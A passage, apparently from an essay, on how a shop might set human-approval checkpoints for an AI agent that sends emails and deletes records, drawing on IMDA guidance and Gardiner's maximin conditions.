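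The shop could therefore let the agent send routine emails, with an hourly limit in case a fault affects them all. A person would still approve unusual messages, such as those with attachments or promises of refunds. The shop could also require approval for deletions and keep deleted records recoverable for seven days. This fits IMDA's guidance, which lets companies choose their checkpoints according to risk.

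Gardiner's conditions also support treating the two requests differently. The shop may have no reliable estimate of how often the agent would delete the wrong records, and it gains little from deleting them immediately, so it can reasonably prepare for the worst case. Banning unreviewed emails would sacrifice much of the agent's benefit, so maximin isn't suitable there.

IMDA's advice to refuse when no supervisor is available works well for routine deletions, which can wait until Monday. But if a customer has asked the shop to erase their data and the legal deadline is Sunday, refusing could make the shop miss it. The shop therefore needs a second person who can approve the deletion.
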